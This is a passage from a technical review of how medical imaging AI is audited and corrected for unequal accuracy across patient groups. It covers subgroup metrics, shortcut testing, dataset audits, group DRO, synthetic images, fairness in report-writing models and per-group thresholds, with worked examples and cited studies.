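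The measures disagree partly because they include different things. If a group's sensitivity is 12 points lower than the reference group's and its FPR is 4 points higher, the second measure is 12 and the third is 8, so only the second exceeds the limit. κ also depends on how much severity varies within a group. Suppose the mean squared difference between the model's scores and the radiologists' is 4 in two groups. If pairing those scores at random would give 40 in one group and 16 in the other, κ is 0.90 in the first and 0.75 in the second, although the model's errors are equally large in both.

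The rules for deciding that a group is affected also differ, and the fixed limit of 10 points is unreliable for small groups. Only 33 patients were 85 or older. If a third of them had moderate or severe disease, as in the whole test set, one missed case would change their sensitivity by 9 points. A model with a true sensitivity of 85% in every group would then exceed the limit for these patients about 40% of the time. The significance rule, by contrast, can easily miss large gaps in small groups.

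In seven of the nine models, sensitivity was outside the limit for patients under 30 and for Black patients, mostly because it was lower. The oldest patients tended to have more false alarms. Disease was more severe in older and White patients, so a shared threshold would produce this pattern if the scores partly followed each group's usual severity. But all nine models were tested on the same patients, so a few unusual X-rays could have affected every result.

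### When a small group appears to do better

AUROC also depends on how much risk varies within a group. Suppose a model's scores are exactly correct probabilities, and 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease. In group A, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 30% risk. In group B, the risks are 2% and 38%. The AUROC is 0.66 in group A and 0.78 in group B. The model estimates risk equally accurately in both groups, but patients in group B are easier to tell apart because their risks differ more.

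In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) think this explains a surprising result from their own model, which uses health records and questionnaires to predict which patients will still be taking opioids months after surgery. Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 patients, yet the model's AUROC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients. A second model, which predicted new long-term use, had AUROCs of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, but that difference was not significant.

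The Black patients varied more in their predicted risk, other illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage. The researchers therefore matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two similar White patients. The first model's AUROC for the matched White patients was 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the number of matches, and was no longer significantly different from its AUROC for Black patients.

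Matching reduced the gap from 6.6 points to about 4 or 5, so the measured characteristics seem to explain less than half of it. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but the matched sample was much smaller, so this is weak evidence that the rest is due to chance. With one match per patient, the 95% interval for White patients ran from 0.83 to 0.94. The model also had a higher false-positive rate among Black patients, so a comparison by that rate would have favoured White patients before matching.

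Something similar could happen with images. If patients in one group tend to reach hospital late, their disease may be advanced and easy to see on a scan. A model could then have a higher AUROC and sensitivity in that group because the patients had received worse care. Ladhania and colleagues recommend that anyone who compares groups by AUROC also compare matched patients. For images, matching on disease severity would be useful, but most archives record only whether disease is present.

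### What studies of commercial products report

Outsiders usually cannot run any of these checks on commercial products. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 published studies that tested 252 radiology products on patients. Their search ended in November 2024, so nearly all the products were probably conventional networks rather than foundation models.

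Most of the studies (392) gave the number of patients by sex, age band or race. Only 83 gave the product's performance for any of these groups, and six of those left out the number of patients in each group. So 77 studies, or 14%, gave both figures, the minimum a reader needs to judge a gap. They covered 52 products, and the review found no such study for the other 200.

Race was the least reported attribute. Forty-five studies gave the racial make-up of their patients, and eight of those also gave results for each race. Reporting was best for chest X-ray products, where 24 of 79 studies gave results for at least one demographic group. Walston and colleagues found no sign that newer studies were more likely to report such results, or that manufacturer-funded studies differed from others.

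An overall figure says little about a small group. If a group makes up a fraction *x* of the patients and overall accuracy is *S*, the group's accuracy is lowest when every error falls within it:

*S*ₘᵢₙ = 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*

For example, a product with 95% accuracy makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients. If one group accounts for 100 of those patients and all 50 errors, the product is 50% accurate for that group and 100% accurate for everyone else. The table gives a group's lowest possible accuracy in other cases.

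| Group's share of patients | Overall accuracy 90% | Overall accuracy 95% | Overall accuracy 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

This is the worst case the overall figure allows, and real gaps are usually far smaller. The formula also works for sensitivity, but *x* must then be the group's share of the sick patients. Walston and colleagues apply it to Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% in 27 studies. Women made up 47% of the patients. If they made up the same share of the sick patients, their sensitivity could be as low as 66%, and if they made up only 35%, it could be as low as 54%. The formula does not apply to AUROC, which is not an average over patients.

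Studies would need to include more patients as well as publish results for each group. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points with 95% confidence, a study needs about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139 sick patients in each group. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, that means about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in the review may be too small to compare the sexes. Even a study that met this standard could measure the difference in sensitivity between men and women only to within about 7 points.

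### What the rules require makers to disclose

According to Walston and colleagues, clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration or a European CE mark indicates that a product performs adequately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Manufacturers also do not have to publish their submitted evidence in a peer-reviewed journal. A separate US criterion, *Decision support interventions* (2025) from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, requires certified health-record software to support a list of "source attributes" for the predictive tools supplied through it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), 31 of these attributes have been in force since January 2025, including the intended population, the training data and how well the tool performs.

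The US is now dropping this requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, takes effect on December 27, 2026, with some amendments following on January 1. ONC proposed to "fully remove" the requirements for these AI "model cards", and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule does so. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes how the health department has also stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever its intent, and an accuracy gap is usually evidence of it. A 2024 rule that Ladhania and colleagues describe as still in effect requires organisations that use AI to make reasonable efforts to reduce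 the risk of discrimination, which is not the same as publishing results. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, advises hospitals themselves to demand transparency from vendors, and provides a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses.

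## Tracing a gap to its cause

When an audit finds a gap that chance is unlikely to explain, developers need to know the cause, because the remedy depends on it. The gap may come from a shortage of images, biased labels, the threshold or a shortcut (an irrelevant clue, such as the type of scanner).

### Matching the test patients

Test-set resampling shows whether a gap comes from differences in age or disease rates between the groups in the test set. It requires a trained model and test images with records of each patient's group, age and diagnosis. The auditor draws images at random from the test set, with replacement, weighting the draw so that the groups end up with similar ages and disease rates, and then recalculates the error rates. If the gap disappears, the differences in age or disease rates probably explain it.

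Suppose a model misses 30% of sick patients under 50 and 10% of older ones, whatever their race. If 60% of the sick Black patients and 30% of the sick White patients are under 50, the model misses 22% of disease in Black patients and 16% in White patients. Resampling the patients so that the two groups match in age removes this gap, which shows that age explains it. The model still misses disease three times as often in younger patients, so explaining the racial gap does not show that the model is harmless.

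Glocker and colleagues evened out race, age and disease rates among the test patients, and found that differences between the patients seem to explain most of the shift for "no finding" but not the shift for effusion. The table gives the result for Black patients minus the result for White patients, in percentage points, before and after this adjustment.

| | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, resampled | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, resampled |
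|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding": false positive rate (FPR) | +3 | 0 | +6 | +1 |
| Pleural effusion: sensitivity | −6 | −6 | −5 | −5 |
| Pleural effusion: FPR | −5 | −3 | −7 | −6 |

Glocker and colleagues conclude from the remaining gaps that the networks are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The AUROC supports this only in CheXpert. In MIMIC-CXR, it was slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients even after resampling (0.90 versus 0.89), which suggests that the gap there comes from a shift in scores instead.

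Resampling can match groups only on what the records contain, and they rarely include disease severity. It also repeats images from small groups instead of adding patients, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The CheXpert test set had 312 "no finding" images from Black patients. The 95% interval for the network's sensitivity on these images ran from 80% to 88% before resampling and from 80% to 82% afterwards.

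### Testing whether a model contains group information

The supervised prediction layer information test, or SPLIT, checks whether a model's features contain information about the patient's demographic group. The tester freezes a trained disease model, replaces its last layer, and trains the new layer to predict the group. The AUROC measures how well it does so. Gichoya and colleagues used this test on disease models and concluded that the models risk relying on race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* used the same kind of test and reports that chest, eye and skin models all contain demographic information.

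A high AUROC shows that the features contain information about the group, but not that the model uses it to score disease. Suppose an encoder reduces each image to two numbers, and the disease score is their sum. An image from group A has the features (3, 1) and an image from group B has (1, 3), so both have a disease score of 4. A new last layer can still separate the groups perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 2 for group A and −2 for group B.

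Glocker and colleagues found that SPLIT can give a high result even when a network has had no chance to learn about race. On CheXpert, the AUROC for recognising Black patients was 0.78 with a disease network trained on all patients, 0.79 with one trained only on White patients, and 0.78 with a network trained only on everyday photographs.

A negative result, meaning an AUROC near 0.5, is more informative because it makes a shift in scores an unlikely cause of the gap. The new last layer could copy the weights of the old one, so if disease scores were consistently higher in one group, SPLIT would detect at least that difference.

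When several linear probes share a foundation model's frozen encoder, SPLIT gives the same result for all of them, so it also cannot explain why the model has a gap for one disease and not for another.

### Removing the information

A more direct approach is to remove an attribute from the features and see what changes. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* did this for 24 attributes, 10 chest findings and six encoders, using MIMIC-CXR. The study fitted a linear regression that predicts the features from the attribute, subtracted the predictions, and retrained a linear classifier on the remainder. The loss of AUROC measures how much the diagnosis depended on the attribute.

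| Attribute | AUROC for recognising it | Average loss of AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The encoders recorded sex most clearly, but the classifiers hardly used it. They relied most on attributes with a strong statistical link to the finding, such as heart failure, which often causes fluid in and around the lungs.

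Removing race also left the average AUROC gap between racial groups almost unchanged, at 0.070 instead of 0.071. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a median gap of 0.046 between racial groups in the same archive, and removing race cannot reduce that part. A more flexible classifier could still recognise race afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC gaps also don't reflect shifts in scores, which may be why Askari and Golnari, who measured missed disease, found smaller age gaps after removing demographic information.

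### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied the amount of demographic information in a model instead of removing it once. They started with a network that detects pleural effusion in images from the NIH archive and added a second output that predicts the patient's age. Positive values of a training setting made the encoder record age more clearly, and negative values suppressed it. They trained 125 networks, using five random starts for each of 25 values.

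For each network, Brown and colleagues measured its diagnostic accuracy, how well a new last layer could predict age, and how much the error rates changed with age. If the gap in error rates grows as age becomes easier to predict, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. They count this as a shortcut only if using age does not considerably improve the diagnosis, because age can also be a legitimate clue.

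To check the method, they repeated it on two altered training sets. In one, they dropped images until patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without it, up from about 3. In the other, they matched the two groups' ages. They also tested whether a network used race to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert, and whether a skin model used age to recognise acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with more demographic information had larger gaps.

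| Diagnosis and attribute | Training data | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Larger age difference | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | Matched ages | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The effusion results are good evidence that the method works, because the correlation rose when the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease and disappeared when they removed it. The results also confirm that SPLIT is a poor guide to gaps. Among networks from which a new layer could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the odds of a positive result changed by about 47% per decade of age in those trained on the data with the larger age difference, but by only 1.6% in those trained on matched ages. For a patient with a 60% chance of a positive result,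 a 47% increase in the odds would raise that chance to 69%.

The acne result is less clear. The skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main reason. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that the labels or images may be worse. But the correlation was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they treated as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Only one of the two correlations was significant at the usual threshold, which is not good evidence that they differ.

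Shortcut testing shows whether a gap depends on demographic information, but not how much of the gap a shortcut causes. It also requires retraining the encoder many times, so an outside auditor cannot use it on a closed model. If some groups are small, random variation in the measured gap can hide a correlation.

### Auditing the data before training

A developer can also look for possible shortcuts before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The work appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

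G-AUDIT needs the images, their disease labels and a list of attributes, which can include the camera or clinic as well as the patient's age or sex. It gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = *H*(label) − *H*(label | attribute)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of the images show cancer, so the uncertainty about each label is 1 bit. Suppose also that two cameras each took half of the images, and that cancer appears in 80% of one camera's images and 20% of the other's. Knowing which camera took an image then reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the utility is 0.28 bits before the tool's adjustment for chance. If cancer were equally common with both cameras, the utility would be zero.

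Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. For skin images, the tool trains separate networks on malignant and benign lesions, because a single network might predict a patient's age partly by recognising the cancer. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a likely shortcut.

In a 2025 preprint, Drenkow and colleagues audited the ISIC 2019 skin image dataset, which has 25,331 training images. The table gives some of the scores.

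| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin type | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and image height probably indicate which camera or clinic supplied the image. The network could predict the original height even though the researchers had resized every image to the same size. ICT&health describes how such a shortcut could arise when a clinic for high-risk patients uses one camera and often places a ruler beside the lesion, while a general clinic uses another camera. A model that relies on these clues could fail on smartphone photographs, which would create a gap between groups if some depend on smartphones more than others.

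To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, trained networks on them, and tested the networks on images where the mark's link to the disease was reversed. With a mark about as informative as the year, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the reversal was complete.

The audit can miss a shortage of images. A collection with 10,000 images of light skin and 10 of dark skin would give skin type a utility of zero if cancer were equally common in both. High scores also don't show that an attribute is a harmful shortcut. Age may predict cancer because cancer is more common in older people, or because doctors labelled their images differently, so an expert has to interpret the scores.

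### Finding missed cases without demographic records

When images come without demographic records, researchers can use slice discovery to look for patients whom a model diagnoses poorly. Software sorts test images that show a disease into clusters, or slices, with similar features and calculates the share of cases the model missed in each. A doctor then examines the slices with the highest shares of missed cases to find out what their images have in common.

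For example, Drenkow and colleagues mention earlier research on chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. A drain is a treatment, so most patients with one have already been diagnosed. If a model relied on drains, slice discovery might find a cluster of images without drains in which the model missed many cases, even if no record listed the drains.

The clusters may not correspond to demographic groups. If the encoder places a group's images far apart, a gap affecting that group may not appear in any cluster. Searching many clusters also produces false alarms. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% everywhere, and software divides 1,000 images of sick patients into 50 clusters of 20. About 80% of the time, at least one cluster will have a measured sensitivity of 60% or less by chance. An auditor should therefore retest the model on new images that fall in any cluster where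 it did badly.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a chest model detects 80% of pneumonia cases in group A and 65% in group B, and the difference is statistically significant. Its false positive rate (FPR) is 12% in group A. If the FPR in group B is 5% and the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, both groups have an AUROC of about 0.92, which suggests that scores are shifted lower in group B. If the FPR in group B is also 12%, its AUROC is only about 0.87, and the model is worse at recognising pneumonia in that group.

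A lower threshold for group B would correct a shift in its scores, but the shift could come from unequal disease rates, missed diagnoses in the training labels or a shortcut such as the portable view. The table shows what an auditor would expect if each cause acted alone. "Threshold" refers to the case where the labels are correct and unequal disease rates have shifted the scores.

| Test | Small training share | Label bias | Shortcut | Threshold |
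|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC in group B | Lower | Equal if missed cases are random, lower if they are mostly faint | Equal or lower | Equal |
| Relabel "healthy" training images | Similar errors in both groups | More missed disease in group B | Similar errors in both groups | Similar errors in both groups |
| Compare patients with the same view and scanner | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks if the view or scanner is the shortcut | Gap remains |
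| Add images of group B from the same source | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Suppress group information in the encoder | Little change | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks if the shortcut is a sign of the group | Gap shrinks |

A developer can test whether group B has too few training images by retraining the model on a quarter, half and all of the group's existing images, while keeping the other groups' images unchanged. If the AUROC in group B rises from 0.82 to 0.85 and then 0.87, more images would probably help. If it is 0.87 every time, a shortage is unlikely, and the disease may be harder to see in these patients. A small separation between the groups in the model's latent space would also be evidence against a shortage.

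Relabelling can distinguish label bias from unequal disease rates. Shortcut testing cannot, because in both cases the model lowers group B's scores by recognising the group. Radiologists who do not know the original labels could read a random sample of images labelled "healthy" from each group, preferably with a later CT scan or laboratory result to reveal disease too faint to see. If 5% of the "healthy" patients in group B and 2% in group A turned out to be sick, the developer would need about 600 images from each group to detect the difference reliably. When the model can't easily tell the groups apart, biased labels may harm both equally, leaving no gap to investigate.

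Several causes can also act together. If adding images of group B reduces the gap from 15 points to 9, a shortage of those images probably explains part of the gap, but the developer still has to test for other causes. A hospital that has bought a closed model can compare AUROCs and match patients by view and scanner, because these tests need only the model's scores, but it cannot retrain the model or check its training labels. It might therefore find that group B's scores are too low but be unable to tell whether the labels or the disease rates are responsible.

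## What rebalancing and other corrections achieve

Each correction for unequal accuracy is based on an assumed cause, so trying it also tests that assumption. If adding images from a group does not improve diagnosis for that group, a shortage of images was probably not the main problem. An improvement is weaker evidence, because a correction can compensate for a cause without removing it. Most corrections also require a record of each patient's group, though at different stages.

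| Correction | Cause it assumes | When it needs the patient's group |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or generating images of a group | Too few examples | Before training |
| Resampling, reweighting or robust optimisation | Training favours the larger group | During training |
| Removing group information | Signs of the group distort the scores | During training |
| A threshold for each group | The group's scores are shifted | At every diagnosis |
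| A threshold for each X-ray view | The view shifts the scores | Never |

### More data and more weight

In resampling, a developer repeats images from small groups or drops images from large ones until all groups appear equally often in training. Reweighting instead multiplies the loss on each image by a weight that is larger for smaller groups. If a group supplies 5% of the images, equal weighting makes each of its images count 19 times as much as an image from outside the group. This keeps training from favoring the majority at the small group's expense, but it doesn't increase the number of patients in the group. In the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues, *m*, the number of examples from the group, stays the same, so the error from having too few examples remains. Wrong labels in the small group also count 19 times as much.

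Collecting more data adds information, but the new patients often come from another hospital. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied the effect of adding patients, using intensive-care records instead of images, from 12 American hospitals with more than 2,000 patients each. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients, added 1,000 patients from the same hospital or another one, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group among 400 test patients.

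Tan and colleagues found no significant relationship between a group's share of the training data and the accuracy for that group, whichever group they examined. Adding patients only from that group did not reliably improve its accuracy either, and larger additions were not consistently better. The similarity between a hospital's patients and the test patients also did not predict how much adding that hospital's data would help. At some hospitals, even adding more data from the same hospital lowered accuracy for a group.

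The study is weaker evidence about small groups than it seems, because noise could easily hide a real benefit from more data. One of the hospitals had 42 Black patients out of 2,529, so a sample of 400 would include about seven, and one more error among them would lower their accuracy by 14 percentage points. In a second experiment on predicting deaths at a Boston hospital, adding emergency patients to the training data for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but only 17 of the urgent patients were Black.

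Tan and colleagues found that accuracy rose when the added data brought the share of positive predictions in a group closer to the share of the group that had the outcome. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If 10% of a group have the outcome and the model predicts it for 30%, at least 20% of the predictions must be wrong. But the finding still suggests checking outcome rates as well as group sizes when choosing new data.

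They also compared choosing which data source to add with recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's scores to match observed frequencies, and concluded that combining the two generally works best. For patients in the "other" ethnic category, the best added source raised accuracy by 6.1 points without recalibration and 8.7 points with it. The worst source lowered accuracy by 3.4 points without recalibration and 13.0 points with it. Recalibration used only 200 patients, which may be too few to represent small groups.

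### Synthetic images

Developers can generate synthetic images when real patients are hard to find. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image that fits a description. They gave rare combinations of group and disease more weight when training the generator, and had physicians choose between pairs of generated images so that the model would learn which signs of disease matter. They then trained diagnostic models on both real and synthetic images, with extra weight for underrepresented groups.

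The published improvements in fairness are 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain MRI. These figures match the average relative change in four measures, one of which tripled for skin images, so they do not mean that the gap between groups shrank by 95.9%. The table gives one of the four measures, "equal opportunity" (the difference between groups in the share of cases detected), on the paper's scale.

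| Training data | Skin | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 7.56 | 0.61 | 1.68 |
| With images from Stable Diffusion, a standard generator | 8.19 | 0.43 | 1.87 |
| With images from FairGen | 2.70 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

For skin images, the gap fell by 64% with FairGen but grew slightly with the standard generator, so synthetic images do not always narrow it. On chest X-rays, the gap was already small, and the standard generator did slightly better than FairGen. Li and colleagues also reweighted the groups when training the diagnostic models, so the synthetic images may not account for all of the improvement.

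Synthetic images can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Li and colleagues warn of unsupported signs of disease, altered anatomy and misleading cues about a patient's group. One of the generators they compared with FairGen produced cartilage resembling an ear instead of a skin lesion. To check their own images, they showed experts a real image and a generated one and asked which better showed the signs of a disease. The experts chose the generated image in 85% of comparisons for skin, 55% for chest and 25% for MRI.

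The MRI result suggests that many generated brain scans lacked convincing signs of dementia. If experts prefer generated skin lesions to real ones, the generator may be producing textbook cases, but a diagnostic model also needs to learn from atypical ones. About 11% of the 2,150 images in the real skin collection showed dark skin. A generator can produce variations on those 230 or so images, but it has little basis for producing a form of the disease that none of them shows. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem with their synthetic retinas by using a second collection with many young patients.

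### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max₍*g*₎ *R*(*g*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and *R*(*g*, θ) is the average loss on group *g*. If the loss is 0.30 in one group and 0.20 in another, only a reduction in the first counts as progress. Focusing on the group with the higher loss helps if training has given that group too little weight. If its loss is high because its labels are wrong, the method pushes the model to fit those labels more closely.

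In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including group DRO, resampling and several methods that remove group information. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten collections of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, retinal images and skin images. No method was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-off group or the gap between groups. This held both for data like the training data and for data from elsewhere.

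Zong and colleagues suggest that each method corrects one cause of unequal accuracy, while real datasets contain several. Resampling, for example, corrects unequal group sizes but not label errors. The highest-ranked method, SWAD, uses no information about demographic groups. It averages the model's weights over many training steps, which tends to make the model less sensitive to changes in the data.

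The methods may still be useful despite this result. Some of the datasets were tiny, including one with 110 brain scans, and comparing average ranks could miss a modest benefit. The main tests also used AUROC, so they would not have detected an improvement from a method that corrected only a shift in scores.

Choosing between finished models had a clearer effect. Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues instead kept the ordinary model with the best result for its worst-off group. Across the datasets, this significantly raised that group's AUROC without significantly lowering overall AUROC. It takes almost no extra work, but it requires enough validation images from each group.

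### Groups based on appearance

Training for the worst-off group is difficult when records of race or age are missing, or when combinations such as older Black women contain few patients. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the recorded groups with clusters of images that have similar features. It chooses the number of clusters with a statistical criterion, then applies an existing fairness method to them.

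Clustering divided the skin collection HAM10000 into seven clusters. Across three datasets, the best method, FairDi, had a worst-group AUROC of 0.851 when trained with recorded groups and 0.869 when trained with clusters. Using clusters also reduced its average gap between the recorded groups from 0.082 to 0.067, compared with 0.105 for ordinary training. Clusters gave smaller gaps than recorded groups for four of the other five fairness methods as well, although five of the seven comparisons in each average used HAM10000.

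The clusters matched the demographic groups only weakly. They differed more in how common cancer was, which ranged from none of the images in one cluster to 66% in another. The method may therefore work mainly by emphasizing hard, often malignant, lesions. Masroor and colleagues prove that no demographic group can have a higher loss than the worst cluster, but the proof assumes that every group consists of whole clusters. In HAM10000, nearly every cluster mixes men and women, so the guarantee does not apply. For example, a cluster with an average loss of 0.20 could have a loss of 0.10 for men and 0.30 for women.

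### Removing demographic information

If a model lowers scores because a patient looks young, a developer might train it to discard signs of age. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a limit on this approach. Let *I*(*a*; *b*) be the mutual information between *a* and *b*, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. Removing group information is effective if ordinary training would have kept some of it:

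*I*(group; ordinary features) > *I*(group; corrected features) = 0

It is harmless if the corrected features still reveal as much about the label as the image does in the test data:

*I*(label; corrected features) = *I*(label; image)

The proof assumes ideal training with unlimited data, in which a model keeps only features that help to predict the label. If ordinary training keeps group features, they must therefore add predictive information beyond the signs of disease in the training data. If removing them does not reduce performance, they must add none in the test data. These conclusions cannot both be true when the training and test data have the same distribution, so Jones and colleagues call removing group features futile in that setting.

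Real networks do not meet the assumption exactly. Glocker and colleagues found information about race even in the features of a random network, so some of the information a method removes may not have affected the diagnosis, and removing it would neither harm nor help. With limited data, removing a misleading feature could also improve a model.

"Harmless" in the theorem also means harmless as measured against the recorded labels, which can be wrong. In the earlier invented example of missed diagnoses, with two groups of equal size, a model detected 70% of the disease in group B when it could recognise the groups and 90% when it could not. Measured against the doctors' labels, the model would lose useful information if it could not recognise the groups, but group B would be better off.

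Removing information about a patient's group is most promising when the training data has a bias that the hospital's own data lacks. Jones and Glocker describe experiments with models trained on biased data and tested on unbiased data. Removing the information helped the disadvantaged group without harming the other when images clearly revealed the patient's group, but it substantially worsened accuracy for both groups when they did not.

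### Fair in one hospital, unfair in another

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) tests corrections on a larger scale, with 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR using combinations of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. The corrections often worked on data from the same hospital. For enlarged hearts, the rate of cases missed by ordinary networks differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and a method that removes group information closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

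This study's results differ from MEDFAIR's partly because it measured missed disease, which a shift in scores affects. A drawback of the correction was that, for "no finding", networks with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, so the same score was more likely to mean different risks for patients in different groups.

Equality between groups also did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. The researchers correlated the networks' gaps in MIMIC-CXR with their gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting pleural effusion, but −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting pneumothorax. It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three. Overall accuracy carried over much better.

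In the preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a network trained on CheXpert that misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy equally often at the hospital that supplied its training data. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital, this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points that an audit at the first hospital could not have revealed.

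Networks whose features contained less information about patients' groups often performed most evenly across those groups at other hospitals. This fits the exception to the futility result. The link between youth and health in one hospital's records may not exist in another's, and a model that never learned the link cannot make errors by relying on it.

### Correcting models that write text

*FairLLaVA* describes a way to remove group information from models that write reports. During fine-tuning, a small classifier predicts the patient's sex, age group and race from the language model's internal features, and the training loss penalizes features that make this possible. To save computation, the developers adjust the connector and a small set of added weights, and leave the rest of the language model unchanged.

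On MIMIC-CXR, the largest age gap in report quality among patients of the same race and sex, measured by GREEN, was 12.9 points, compared with 17.3 for LLaVA-Rad. The race gap fell from 6.3 to 4.8 points and the sex gap from 3.5 to 2.7. Targeting a single attribute usually improved results for that attribute but worsened them for the other two, so the main version targets all three.

A model that writes bad reports for everyone can look fair, as the earlier comparison of MedGemma-4B with LLaVA-Rad showed. The researchers therefore use an equity-scaled score:

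score = overall quality / (1 + gap)

Dividing the overall score by one plus the gap does not fully solve the problem. With the overall scores and age gaps from that comparison, LLaVA-Rad gets 35.8/(1 + 16.9) = 2.0 and MedGemma gets 20.0/(1 + 5.6) = 3.0, so the model with the lower overall score still ranks higher. The ranking also depends on the units. With fractions in place of percentages, it reverses, because LLaVA-Rad gets 0.358/1.169 = 0.31 and MedGemma gets 0.200/1.056 = 0.19. Reporting overall quality and the gap separately is safer.

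Developers who cannot retrain a model can instead choose the worked examples in its prompt. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* tests a method that picks examples similar to the patient's case while balancing demographic groups and diagnoses. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B eight examples before asking it to detect glaucoma, an eye disease.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Sex gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap | Average gap |
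|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Balanced | 66.4% | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Including examples, whether random or balanced, produced nearly all of the improvement. Balanced selection lowered the average gap by only 0.3 points more than random selection did, and its race gap was larger. Another table in the same paper gives the race gap with eight balanced examples as 4.2 points instead of 7.1, so it is unclear whether balancing widened or narrowed that gap relative to random selection. With about 1,000 test images, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

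The researchers attribute the gaps to demographic imbalance in the examples, because the gaps tended to be larger when the examples were less balanced. But ethnicity had both the least balanced examples and some very small patient groups, so chance could explain part of the correlation.

### Separate thresholds

Setting a different threshold for each group directly corrects a shift in scores. It needs no retraining, and a hospital can do it with a closed model if the software reports scores. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, lowering group B's threshold from 1.16 to 0.66 raised sensitivity in that group from 63% to 80%, the same as in group A.

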